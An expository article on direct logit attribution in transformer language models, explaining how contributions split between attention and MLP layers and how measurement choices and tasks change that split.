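# How consistent direct logit attribution is across language models and tasks

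## How a transformer's output divides into parts

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a method from interpretability research, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A language model assigns a score to every word or word fragment that might come next in a text. DLA splits one such score into a sum of contributions from the parts of the model. Most language models alternate attention layers and MLP layers, so one can ask how the score divides between the two types, and whether it divides the same way in other models and on other tasks.

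### From tokens to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a GPT-2 model produces a probability for each of those tokens being the next one.

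A transformer starts by looking up each token's vector (a list of numbers), called the token embedding, in a table. GPT-2 then adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

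An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the current position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from the residual stream at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Each output of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of each type, with 12 heads in every attention layer.

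After the last layer, the final normalization rescales the residual stream. The unembedding matrix then turns the rescaled stream at the last position into one number for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits affect the prediction.

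### The contribution of one component

Layers only add to the residual stream. The final stream is therefore the sum of everything that went into it. Write e for the embedding at the last position, a₁ for the output of the first attention layer there, m₁ for that of the first MLP layer, and so on up to layer n:

z = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

An attention layer's output is itself a sum over heads, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Multiplying each head's result by its own block of the layer's output matrix and adding the products gives the same vector as the usual method of stacking the results and multiplying by the whole matrix. GPT-2 small then has 157 terms, leaving aside some constant bias vectors: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. An MLP layer's output is also a sum over its neurons, and a head's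 output is a sum over the tokens it draws on. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) use the sum over tokens in *Summing Up The Facts* to attribute one head's contribution to separate words of the prompt.

The final normalization stands between this sum and the logits. In its simpler version, RMSNorm, it divides z by σ, the root mean square of the entries of z, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. (GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned constant.) Let u be the unembedding vector of the token "Mary", with the gains multiplied in. The logit of "Mary" is the dot product of z and u, divided by σ, and it splits along the same lines as z:

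logit = (z · u) / σ = (e · u) / σ + (a₁ · u) / σ + (m₁ · u) / σ + …

The DLA of a component with output c is its term in this sum:

DLA(c) = (c · u) / σ

A positive value means that the component's output raised the logit, and a negative value means that it lowered it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) fix σ at the value it had when the model ran, which makes each term linear in the component's output. Because σ depends on all the components together, fixing it ignores each component's effect on σ. Once σ is fixed, the terms add up exactly to the logit, apart from bias constants, in any transformer of this design and on any prompt. This follows from arithmetic, but researchers have to measure how large the terms are.

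The embedding also contributes a term, so the attention and MLP terms may not add up to the whole logit. McGrath and colleagues omit the embedding term from the sum in their derivation. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a separate path from the current token directly to the unembedding. This path can only represent which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

A single logit has an arbitrary zero point, because only differences affect the prediction. McGrath and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, use the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one. For the sentence about the store this is "Mary" minus "John", and the attribution becomes

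DLA(c) = c · (u(Mary) − u(John)) / σ

GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences of this form. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Chughtai and colleagues object that the subtraction leaves out part of the task. Completing the sentence requires determining that a name should come next and determining which name, and subtracting the "John" logit from the "Mary" logit isolates the second step. A component that adds 4 to the logits of both names helps the prediction considerably but contributes zero to the logit difference. The split of a logit and the split of a logit difference can therefore disagree on the same prompt even when both are correct.

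### The logit lens

An older technique applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. This is the logit lens. It gives the running total up to that layer, where DLA gives one term. Suppose the total stands at 1.0 after layer 9, and in layer 10 the attention layer adds 2.0 and the MLP layer takes away 0.5. The lens reads 1.0 after layer 9 and 2.5 after layer 10. DLA reads 2.0 for the attention layer and −0.5 for the MLP layer, and only these two figures are of use for a split. (The numbers match this neatly only with one σ throughout. The lens normally takes σ from the unfinished stream.)

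The literature does not always distinguish DLA from the logit lens. McGrath and colleagues use "logit lens" for the unembedding of a single layer's output, which is DLA as defined above. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), a study of how GPT-2 completes a range of years, also applies a "logit lens" to single components, but leaves out the normalization. The paper compares the results with those of a method that includes it, and for neurons in one MLP layer they differ only in magnitude. That is good enough for finding out which neurons matter, but differences in magnitude can distort each component's share of the output. A factor common to all components would cancel out of the shares, but factors that vary from one component to the next would not.

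*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that features may be represented differently at different depths. DLA avoids part of this problem because it does not treat an intermediate residual stream as a prediction, and each component's vector does pass through the unembedding at the end. However, DLA cannot measure the importance of a vector that matters mainly as input to later layers. Such a vector may be necessary for the answer even if its direction is far from the one for "Mary".

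### Direct, indirect and total effects

A component thus affects the output directly, because its vector stays in the residual stream until the unembedding, and indirectly, by changing what later components add. In *Direct logit attribution*, Wendler (2024) leaves out the normalization and writes the logits as W(a + R(a)), where W is the unembedding, a is the output of a head and R(a) is everything the later layers compute. DLA measures only the head's direct effect, W·a, and not the indirect term, W·R(a).

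An invented model with three components illustrates the difference. Head A comes first and adds 1 to the logit difference. MLP layer B takes A's output as its input and adds twice as much as A, or 2. Head C adds 1 regardless of what came before it. The embedding contributes nothing and σ stays fixed. The logit difference is 4, and DLA attributes 2 to attention and 2 to the MLP layer.

Now set A's output to zero, which is the simplest form of ablation (replacing a component's output with a neutral value). Three different experiments are possible:

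| Experiment | A | B | C | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | |
| Direct effect: remove A, hold B and C as they were | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Indirect effect: keep A, but compute B and C as if A were gone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total effect: remove A and recompute B and C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A's direct effect accounts for a quarter of the logit difference, and its total effect accounts for three quarters. B's half of the even split depends entirely on A. Both descriptions are correct, but someone with only the DLA figures could not tell this model from one in which B worked independently of A.

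The definitions follow McGrath and colleagues, except that they count the change as the new value minus the old, so removing a useful component has a negative effect. When a component's output is replaced with zero, the drop in the logit from the direct effect is exactly the DLA. Activation patching instead replaces the output with the same component's output on a different prompt, so the direct effect also includes the substitute's contribution to the logit. McGrath and colleagues consider this contribution negligible if the other prompts are well chosen.

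In the table, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total (1 + 2 = 3) because the output is a plain sum. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a paper on causal inference, proves a weaker relation for the general case: the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The two formulas agree when reversing a change only flips the sign of its direct effect. In a real transformer, removing a component changes σ, so the effects add up only approximately. Either effect can be the larger one. *Successor Heads* (2023), on a type of head that promotes the next item of an ordered series (Tuesday after Monday), argues that the direct effect is the largest of the three for the head it examines, while in the invented model the indirect effect of A is twice the direct effect.

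A component can directly affect the next token only through its output at the last token position, because an attention head has to bring forward anything at an earlier position. For a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", Chughtai and colleagues cite earlier work in which early MLP layers add stored facts about the Colosseum to the residual stream at the position of its name, before the prompt mentions a country. A head later carries the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. DLA attributes this contribution to attention and none of it to the MLP layers that retrieved the fact.

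Some authors use "direct" more loosely. Wang and colleagues count a path from a head to the logits as direct if it passes through no other head, even if it passes through MLP layers. By that definition, the direct effect of A in the table would be 3 rather than 1, so figures from their experiments are not comparable with DLA figures in the strict sense.

### Origins of the method

In 2020, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous member of the online forum LessWrong, introduced the logit lens. A year later, Elhage and colleagues started from the same linear structure, but because the residual stream is a sum of many outputs, they preferred to multiply out the weights and see how each part connects to the logits rather than study the stream itself. They computed what they called the "logit effect" of an induction head, a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token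 that followed it. Their models had at most two layers and no MLP layers, and their analysis ignored normalization.

Wang and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They multiplied the outputs of certain late heads by the unembedding vectors of the two names and compared each product with how strongly the head attended to that name. The correlation was above 0.81 over 500 examples, which supported their view that these heads copy names into the output. They acknowledge in a footnote that the products omit the final normalization's scaling, and they left studying the MLP layers more closely to future work.

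The studies that gave rise to direct logit attribution (DLA) do not report a measured split between attention and MLP layers, although McGrath and colleagues computed the contribution of every layer of both types. They used one model, with 7 billion parameters, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual-recall prompts. Chughtai and colleagues define DLA under its present name, as an extension of the logit lens to individual components.

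### Three claims about consistency

Calling DLA "consistent across models and tasks" may mean that the split is even, with attention and MLP layers each supplying about half of the output, or that it is stable, staying near some value that need not be one half. If attention supplied 70% on every task in a model family, the split would be stable but uneven. The split could also average 50% without being stable, if attention supplied 20% on some tasks and 80% on others. Both claims also depend on whether one adds up the signed contributions or their absolute values.

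A different claim is that the same kinds of component produce the answer in every model. Chughtai and colleagues offer evidence for this. In Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, they found that four kinds of component add to the logit of the right answer: attention heads that draw on the subject of a question, heads that draw on the relation it asks about, heads that draw on both, and MLP layers. They report similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia models of other sizes. These findings could hold in every transformer even if the MLP layers' share of the logit varied from a tenth in one model to two thirds in another.

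## How the choice of measure changes the split

One run of a model on one prompt can yield several arithmetically correct splits. In an invented example, a model has two attention layers and two MLP layers. On one prompt, the attention layers add 6 and −2 to the logit of the correct token, and the MLP layers add 5 and −1. We assume for now that the embedding and biases add nothing, so the attention layers and the MLP layers each contribute a net 4, and the logit is 8.

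The signed share of a group of components is its net contribution divided by the net total. Both groups have a signed share of 50%, which looks like good evidence for an even split.

But the same layers also affect the logits of wrong tokens. Suppose attention adds 1 to the logit of one wrong token and the MLP layers add 3. The logit difference is then 8 − 4 = 4. Attention supplies 4 − 1 = 3 of it and the MLP layers supply 4 − 3 = 1, so the split is now 75/25. The MLP layers' share is smaller because they raise the wrong token's logit nearly as much as the correct one's.

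Signed shares also hide cancellation within a group. The absolute share counts the canceling contributions by adding up the absolute values of a group's contributions and dividing by the same sum over all groups. On the correct token's logit, attention's absolute sum is 6 + 2 = 8 and the MLP layers' is 5 + 1 = 6, a split of 57/43. If the first attention layer consists of a head that adds 8 and a head that subtracts 2, attention's absolute sum rises to 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 and the split becomes 67/33.

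| Measure | Attention | MLP layers | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, correct token's logit | 4 | 4 | 50/50 |
| Signed, logit difference | 3 | 1 | 75/25 |
| Absolute, correct token's logit, by layer | 8 | 6 | 57/43 |
| Absolute, same logit, first attention layer by head | 12 | 6 | 67/33 |

### Absolute shares and the size of the parts

Dividing a component into smaller parts can raise its absolute sum but never lower it, because parts with opposite signs cancel when added directly but not when their absolute values are added (|a + b| ≤ |a| + |b|). Dividing attention into heads while keeping each MLP layer whole therefore biases the absolute share towards attention.

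Dividing the MLP layers into neurons shifts the split toward the MLP layers instead, possibly by much more. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 small, that means 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, against 12 heads in each attention layer. Suppose the 5 from the first MLP layer is the sum of neurons that add 15 and neurons that subtract 10. The MLP sum is then 25 + 1 = 26 against attention's 12, and attention's share drops from 67% to 32%. Signed shares don't change when a layer is divided, because its parts always add up to the same net figure.

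Comparing the strongest single components is also a poor way to measure the split between attention and MLPs, because one head is a small part of attention while one layer is a large part of the MLP total. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors that language models make in mathematics, compares the strongest attention head with the strongest MLP layer in the same units. This is useful for checking whether any one head could account for an error. In the worked example, the same comparison would give 8 for the head and 5 for the MLP layer, although attention and the MLPs have equal net contributions.

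### Raw logits do not fix the split

There is a deeper problem with the 50/50 figure in the worked example: one can change it to almost anything without changing the model's predictions. Add the same vector v to the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary. The logit of token i, (z · uᵢ) / σ, becomes

(z · (uᵢ + v)) / σ = (z · uᵢ) / σ + (z · v) / σ

The extra term is the same for every token, so every probability stays as it was. The contribution of a component with output c, however, changes by

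(c · v) / σ

which generally differs from one component to the next.

This can move the split from 50/50 to 100/0. Let a be the sum of the attention outputs in the worked example and m the sum of the MLP outputs. Unless a and m lie along the same line, there is a v for which (a · v) / σ = 4 and (m · v) / σ = −4. With that v, attention contributes 8 to the correct token's logit and the MLP layers contribute 0. The two changes cancel, so the logits on this prompt stay the same, provided that the embedding still adds nothing. On other prompts, all the logits may shift by the same amount, which doesn't affect the predictions.

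Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that adding the same vector to every unembedding leaves the output probabilities unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) relies on this fact when it subtracts a constant vector from all unembeddings. Lee and Kondor also describe transforming the final hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and transforming the unembedding to compensate. This leaves every dot product the same, so each component's contribution does not change.

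Real models have a common shift in their unembedding vectors, and training gives no reason to prefer that shift over any other. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, cite earlier work that traces the shift to Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. They trained models of 16 million to 221 million parameters, some in the ordinary way and some with the average unembedding vector subtracted after every training step. The best loss (the measure of prediction error that training minimizes) was virtually the same for both, at 3.05 for each version of the largest model. In the ordinary models, the average logit diverged at higher learning rates. Raw-logit shares could therefore differ between two models partly because their developers chose different training settings.

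Subtracting the average unembedding vector from every token's vector, known as centring, removes the freedom. If every vector gains v, the average gains v too, and the subtraction takes it out again. Stollenwerk and colleagues prove that centring makes the average logit zero and leaves the probabilities alone. The logit difference removes the freedom just as well, because v appears in both unembedding vectors and cancels:

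c · ((u(correct) + v) − (u(wrong) + v)) = c · (u(correct) − u(wrong))

Centring is common practice. The interpretability library TransformerLens does it by default, on the grounds that components which add something to every logit would otherwise mislead researchers (*transformer_lens.weight_processing module*). *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) centres the unembedding vectors before listing the tokens that an attention head promotes. Uncentred unembedding vectors lean towards a common direction, somewhat opposite to the constant that the final LayerNorm adds, so that constant tends to lower raw logits across the vocabulary. No component's share should include this effect.

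The argument assumes that the softmax is applied directly to the logits. Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, first passes each logit l through the function c · tanh(l / c), which keeps it between −c and c. Stollenwerk and colleagues give 30 as the default value of c. With that cap, logits of 20 and 10 end up 7.8 apart. Adding 10 to both before the cap reduces the gap to 5.4, so a common shift does change the probabilities. The cap is also nonlinear, so contributions add up to the logit before the cap but not to the logit after it.

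### Reference token, target token and position

A centred logit also depends on a reference. It equals the average of the logit differences between the target token and every token in the vocabulary, so the reference is the whole vocabulary with equal weights. In the sentence about Mary and John, components that promote names in general get credit under this measure but not under the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Chughtai and colleagues objected to the logit difference for that reason.

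The split also depends on which wrong token is used as the reference, even if every candidate is plausible. The wrong token in the worked example received 1 from attention and 3 from the MLP layers. Suppose another wrong token received 3 from attention and 1 from the MLP layers. Its logit is also 4, so the logit difference is still 4, but attention now supplies 1 and the MLP layers supply 3. The split between attention and the MLP layers changes from 75/25 to 25/75. Using the average of the two wrong tokens' logits as the reference gives a 50/50 split.

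Published work uses each kind of reference. McGrath and colleagues subtract the vocabulary average. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which studies how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, measures effects on the correct answer's letter relative to the other answer letters. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) defines DLA with "some reference embedding", which leaves the choice open. None of these choices is wrong. Using the other answer letters suits a question about how the model picks an answer, while using the vocabulary average also includes the step of recognizing that a letter should come next.

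The target also varies. McGrath and colleagues use the token that the model ranks highest. The model can complete their prompts correctly, so this should usually be the right answer, but on harder prompts the highest-ranked token would often differ from the correct one. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* studies errors and measures the lead of the incorrect sign that the model wrote, so a positive contribution pushes towards the mistake. Swapping the two tokens in a plain logit difference reverses the sign of every contribution but leaves the shares unchanged, whereas changing the target of a single logit can change the contributions' sizes, signs and shares.

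Another choice is where in the text to read the contributions. McGrath and colleagues read them at the last position of the prompt. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* also looks at earlier positions. Certain heads in Chinchilla attend to the correct answer's letter, and the paper traces what those heads read there by passing the outputs of earlier components through each head's matrices and then through the unembedding. At the positions of the letters, only the MLP layers, mostly those after layer 15, and possibly the first attention layer seem to matter much. DLA at the last position would attribute the MLP layers' contribution to attention, as it did with the fact about the Colosseum.

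### Embeddings and biases

The worked example has so far left out the embedding. If the embedding adds 2 to the correct token's logit, the logit becomes 10, with 40% from attention, 40% from the MLP layers and 20% from the embedding. Leaving the embedding out restores the 50/50 split, while grouping it with the MLP layers gives 40% for attention and 60% for the rest. All three splits describe the same run, so attention can supply 40% of the logit and still contribute as much as the MLP layers.

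The split also depends on how one treats biases, the constants that layers add whatever the input. One could give them a separate term or count them with the layer that adds them. Elhage and colleagues note that in attention-only models, they mostly amount to biases on the logits, a fixed preference for some tokens over others. Which treatment is right can't be determined from the model's behaviour, because, as Lee and Kondor show, shifting the final hidden vectors by a constant and adjusting the output biases to compensate leaves every logit unchanged. For the same reason, centring or using a logit difference doesn't settle the choice.

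Software defaults can determine the choice of measure without the user noticing. Each attention head may have a value bias, a constant added to the value it computes for every token. Because the head's attention weights add up to 1, this constant always has the same effect on the head's output. By default, TransformerLens moves all these constants into a single bias for the layer, on the grounds that it doesn't matter which head each one belongs to.

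In the worked example, this can change the absolute share. Suppose the first head's value bias contributes 3 of that head's 8, and the second head's value bias contributes −3. After the library moves both constants out of the heads, the heads contribute 5 and 1, and the layer's new bias contributes 3 − 3 = 0. Attention's absolute sum is then 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 rather than 12, and the split goes from 67/33 back to 57/43, although the model still computes the same function.

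If the counted contributions don't add up to the model's logit or logit difference, some have been omitted, and the shares refer to only part of the output.

### Totals near zero

Signed shares lie between 0 and 100% only when both groups' contributions have the same sign. If we replace the wrong token in the worked example with one that receives 1 from attention and 6 from the MLP layers, the logit difference is 8 − 7 = 1. Attention contributes 3 and the MLP layers −2, so their signed shares are 300% and −200%. This means that attention contributes three times the logit difference, and the MLP layers cancel two thirds of that contribution.

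The shares are also unstable when the total is near zero. If the MLP layers add 6.9 to the wrong token rather than 6, the total is 0.1, attention's share is 3,000% and the MLP layers' share is −2,900%. If they add 7.1, the total is −0.1 and attention's share is −3,000%, although attention's contribution has not changed. If they add exactly 7, the total is zero and the shares are undefined.

If A and M are the net contributions of attention and the MLP layers, attention's signed share is A / (A + M). A small change in M alters this share by about −A / (A + M)² times that change, so for a fixed A, halving the total makes the share four times as sensitive. With A at 3, a change of 0.1 in M moves attention's share by about 2 percentage points when the total is 4, and by nearly 30 when the total is 1.

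Totals near zero occur whenever a model is close to undecided between the two tokens, so this affects hard prompts more than easy ones. A researcher can drop such prompts, but then the split describes only prompts on which the model clearly preferred one token. Absolute shares always stay between 0 and 100%, even when the net total is small, but they do not show whether a group helped or hurt the answer.

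### From one prompt to many

To describe a task, a researcher has to combine results from many prompts, either by computing the share on each prompt and averaging the shares, or by averaging the contributions first and then computing one share. Suppose attention and the MLP layers contribute 3 and 1 on one prompt, and 2 and 18 on another. Attention's shares are 75% and 10%, which average 42.5%. If the contributions are averaged first, attention contributes 2.5 out of 12, or 21%.

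The gap arises because the share of averages weights each prompt by its total. If prompt i has total Tᵢ and attention share sᵢ, then

share of averages = (T₁s₁ + T₂s₂ + …) / (T₁ + T₂ + …)

In the share of averages, the prompt with a total of 20 counts five times as much as the one with a total of 4. Averaging the shares weights all prompts equally, but a total near zero can distort the result. If attention contributes 3 and the MLP layers contribute −2.9 on a third prompt, the total for that prompt is only 0.1. Including it raises the average of the shares to 1,028%, but the share of averages to only 33%.

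The share of averages has a weakness of its own, which concerns σ. Within one prompt σ cancels out of the shares, but across prompts it does not. Suppose that before division by σ, attention and the MLP layers have 30 and 10 on one prompt, where σ is 10, and 10 and 30 on another, where σ is 5. After division the figures are 3 and 1 on one prompt, 2 and 6 on the other. Attention's share is 75% on one and 25% on the other either way, so the average share is 50% with or without σ. The share of averages is 40/80 = 50% without σ but 5/12 = 42% with it. A study that leaves σ out can therefore still report correct signed shares for single prompts, but its share of averages will generally be off. (Holding σ fixed within a prompt has its own cost, a separate matter.)

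Averaging can also hide a component. A head that adds 5 on half of the prompts and subtracts 5 on the other half has an average contribution of 0 but an average absolute contribution of 5. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* averages each head's contribution over samples to find heads worth a closer look, and a signed average would hide a head whose contributions cancel in this way. McGrath and colleagues plot results for individual prompts alongside the average, which lets readers see whether the average is typical.

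A third kind of share, the variance share, is defined only across prompts. It is the fraction of the variation in the output that comes from variation in a group's contribution. Suppose attention and the MLP layers contribute 3 and 2 on one prompt, and 5 and 6 on another. Both groups average 4, so the share of averages is 50/50. Attention's contribution has a variance of 1, the MLP layers' contribution has a variance of 4, and their sum, which goes from 5 to 11, has a variance of 9. The remaining 4 comes from the two contributions rising together. If this joint part is assigned to neither group, attention has 11% and the MLP layers have 44%. If it is divided equally, the split is 33/67.

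A large but constant contribution has no variance, so its variance share is zero. Squaring also gives large contributions more weight than small ones, so the variance share can differ sharply from the absolute share. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports both kinds of measure for 50 transformers that classify elliptic curves, objects from number theory, by a property called rank. The MLP layer with the largest effect has a mean absolute contribution 3.2 times that of the other MLP layer and 7.5 times that of an individual attention head. The heads together account for less than 15% of the variance in the logits.

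Attention could matter more in these models than those results suggest, because the heads' share of the output depends on the measure. With the largest MLP contribution set to 1, the other MLP layer contributes about 0.31 and a head about 0.13. Ten such heads would match both MLP layers combined, giving an absolute split near 50/50. If all the contributions varied independently and in proportion to their sizes, the same ten heads would account for only about 14% of the variance.

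The paper's formula for the logit difference includes heads and MLP layers but no embedding or bias term. This omission probably has little effect on a variance share, because the models produce their answer at a special token, and if that token has the same embedding for every curve, its direct contribution is constant. The omission could distort a signed share.

### What to state alongside a split

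Publishing every layer's signed contribution on every prompt, together with σ, would let readers compute most of these shares for themselves. Where a study gives only a summary percentage, readers can compare it with another only if both studies state:

- the model and the prompts, including whether the researchers dropped prompts that the model got wrong or on which the total was small
- the target token: the correct one, the highest-ranked one or the one the model wrote
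- the reference: none, the vocabulary average, one wrong token or several, and how the researchers chose them
- the position or positions in the text at which they read the contributions
- the parts they counted, and whether they divided attention into heads or MLP layers into neurons
- the treatment of the embedding and the biases, including any changes that software made to the weights beforehand
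- the type of share (signed, absolute or variance) and, for variance, who gets the joint part
- the order of averaging, and whether they took absolute values before or after it
- the value of σ they used, if any, and whether the model caps its logits
- the spread of the results across prompts as well as the average

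## How the split differs between tasks

No published study appears to report an even split between attention and MLP layers across a whole language model. The closest figures come from Chughtai and colleagues, who studied factual recall in Pythia-2.8b. They attribute 69% of the right answer's logit to attention heads (18%, 24% and 27% from three groups of heads) and 30% to MLP layers.

These are shares of the mean-centred logit over 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as "is in the country of". Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts the model could handle, meaning those on which the right answer was among its ten highest-ranked tokens. The percentages also leave out several components that lowered the right answer's logit. If all the omitted components were heads, they would have to subtract 39 points, more than half of what the other heads added, to bring attention down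 to the MLP layers' 30. If they were MLP layers, the full split would be even further from 50/50.

### Factual recall, relation by relation

The three groups of heads come from splitting each head's contribution according to the token it read from. On the prompt about the Colosseum, a head in layer 23 added about 1.26 to the logit of "Italy", of which 0.96 came from the words "The Colosseum" and 0.30 from "is in the country of".

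Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much to its direct logit attribution as the relation's tokens, on average over prompts with the same relation. Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and mixed heads lie in between. They acknowledge that the cutoff of ten is somewhat arbitrary and warn that the method may mislead on longer prompts, where models can store information on intermediate tokens.

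Subject heads promote facts about the subject, even ones unrelated to the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, one subject head still promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote many answers of the right kind, such as countries, without favouring the correct one. The MLP layers at the last position have a similar effect on a wider range of words.

The MLP layers' 30% share therefore depends heavily on the reference, because a mean-centred logit includes any boost to countries in general. In a logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain", most of the contribution from the MLP layers and the relation heads would cancel, so subject heads and mixed heads would account for most of the total. The MLP layers' share could even be negative, because they raised the right answer's logit less than they raised the logits of other leading answers of the same kind.

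The balance also varied between relations. Chughtai and colleagues removed each group's direct contribution to the logits and measured how much the model's loss rose. The table gives the increase in percent:

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17 | 254 | 346 | 483 |
| is in the country of | 250 | 710 | 375 | 207 |
| has the capital city of | 67 | 206 | 91 | 223 |
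| plays in the league called the | 170 | 97 | 186 | 105 |
| is a professor at the university of | 128 | 503 | 79 | 714 |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191 | 11 | 69 | 189 |
| is a product by the company of | 112 | 578 | 146 | 249 |
| is from the country of | 197 | 235 | 101 | 256 |

Of the four removals, removing the MLP layers' contribution did the most damage for a person's sport and the least for a landmark's country. Each of the three groups of heads was also the most damaging to remove for at least one relation. The percentages are not shares of a total, because loss is not a sum of contributions. Each row is also based on only 6 to 15 prompts. Still, the results make it doubtful that the 69/30 split describes factual recall in general, even in this model.

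### Names, dates and sums

Two tasks can be compared within GPT-2 small. One is indirect object identification, the task in the sentences about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues described a circuit (a set of components that together perform a task) for it with 26 attention heads and no MLP layers. Three "name mover" heads in the last few layers had the largest positive effects on the logit difference. They attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, while two other late heads reduce the logit difference.

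This suggests that attention contributes the larger share, but it doesn't measure the split. Wang and colleagues' direct effects include paths through later MLP layers, and their logit difference would not capture any MLP contribution that promotes names in general.

In the other task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a two-digit year, which should be greater than 11. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that the last few MLP layers raise the probability of years after the starting year. Attention heads first bring information about the starting year to the last position. Individual MLP neurons then suppress earlier years and promote later ones, and the boundary shifts with the starting year.

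In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire later repeated the logit attribution with a different way of dividing up the MLP layers. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. The transcoder is a second network that approximates the outputs of the MLP layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike a neuron, which adds one vector to the residual stream, a transcoder feature can add vectors in its own layer and every later one. Goodfire summed each feature's vectors and took the dot product with each year's unembedding vector, leaving out the final normalization, as the 2023 study did.

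The repeat again found features that promote large years, but some of them hardly responded to the starting year. The feature with the strongest link to the answer "18" promoted end years above 60 most strongly and suppressed those below about 12. It promoted "62" even when the war began in 1790. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted end years from about 10 to 30. Several such narrow features could together produce the comparison that single neurons seemed to perform.

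Part of the difference may also arise because Goodfire selected features on a single prompt, about 1711, and then measured them on about 100 prompts with different starting years. One would expect that selection to find a feature that suppresses years below 12. In any case, the transcoder approximates only MLP outputs, so this analysis can show how the MLP layers' contribution is split among features but cannot measure attention's share.

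Results on the two tasks suggest that the same model can rely mainly on attention heads for one answer and on MLP layers for another. We can't tell how large the change is, because neither line of work provides the total contributions of heads and MLP layers on both tasks, measured in the same way.

MLP layers also appear to have a large role in arithmetic. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, concluded that attention carries information about the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLP layers produce information about the result. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a sparse set of MLP neurons, each of which responds to a simple numerical pattern and promotes the answers that fit it.

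Both studies rely mainly on interventions rather than a complete sum of direct contributions, so neither gives a split. No arithmetic study from 2025 or 2026 appears to give one either. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* compares direct contributions to sign errors, but only for the strongest head and the strongest MLP layer.

### Labels from examples and forbidden words

Studies of larger and more recent models have produced component figures for two other tasks, with opposite results. In the first task, the prompt contains sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and the model has to label a new sentence. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied this task in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the residual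 stream at the position of its label. Later heads find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them to the output.

In a model with 36 layers, attention contributed +0.66 in the last six layers and +0.14 in the nine layers before them, while the late MLP layers contributed −0.11. These three figures sum to 0.69, so attention's signed share is 0.80 / 0.69 = 116% and the late MLP layers' share is −16%. Including the earlier layers and the embedding could change both percentages.

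No single head contributed more than 0.2 to the answer. Gao and Gao point out that a total of 1.3 therefore requires at least seven heads. Looking only at the strongest head would greatly understate attention's contribution to this task. The net figures also hide opposing effects within attention, since about two dozen heads push against the label the model saw most recently.

Prompts for the same classification task can also draw on different components, depending on their labels. When the labels were words that describe the classes, the same types of head carried the part of the prediction that followed the examples, but components outside the circuit carried the part that followed the meaning of the words.

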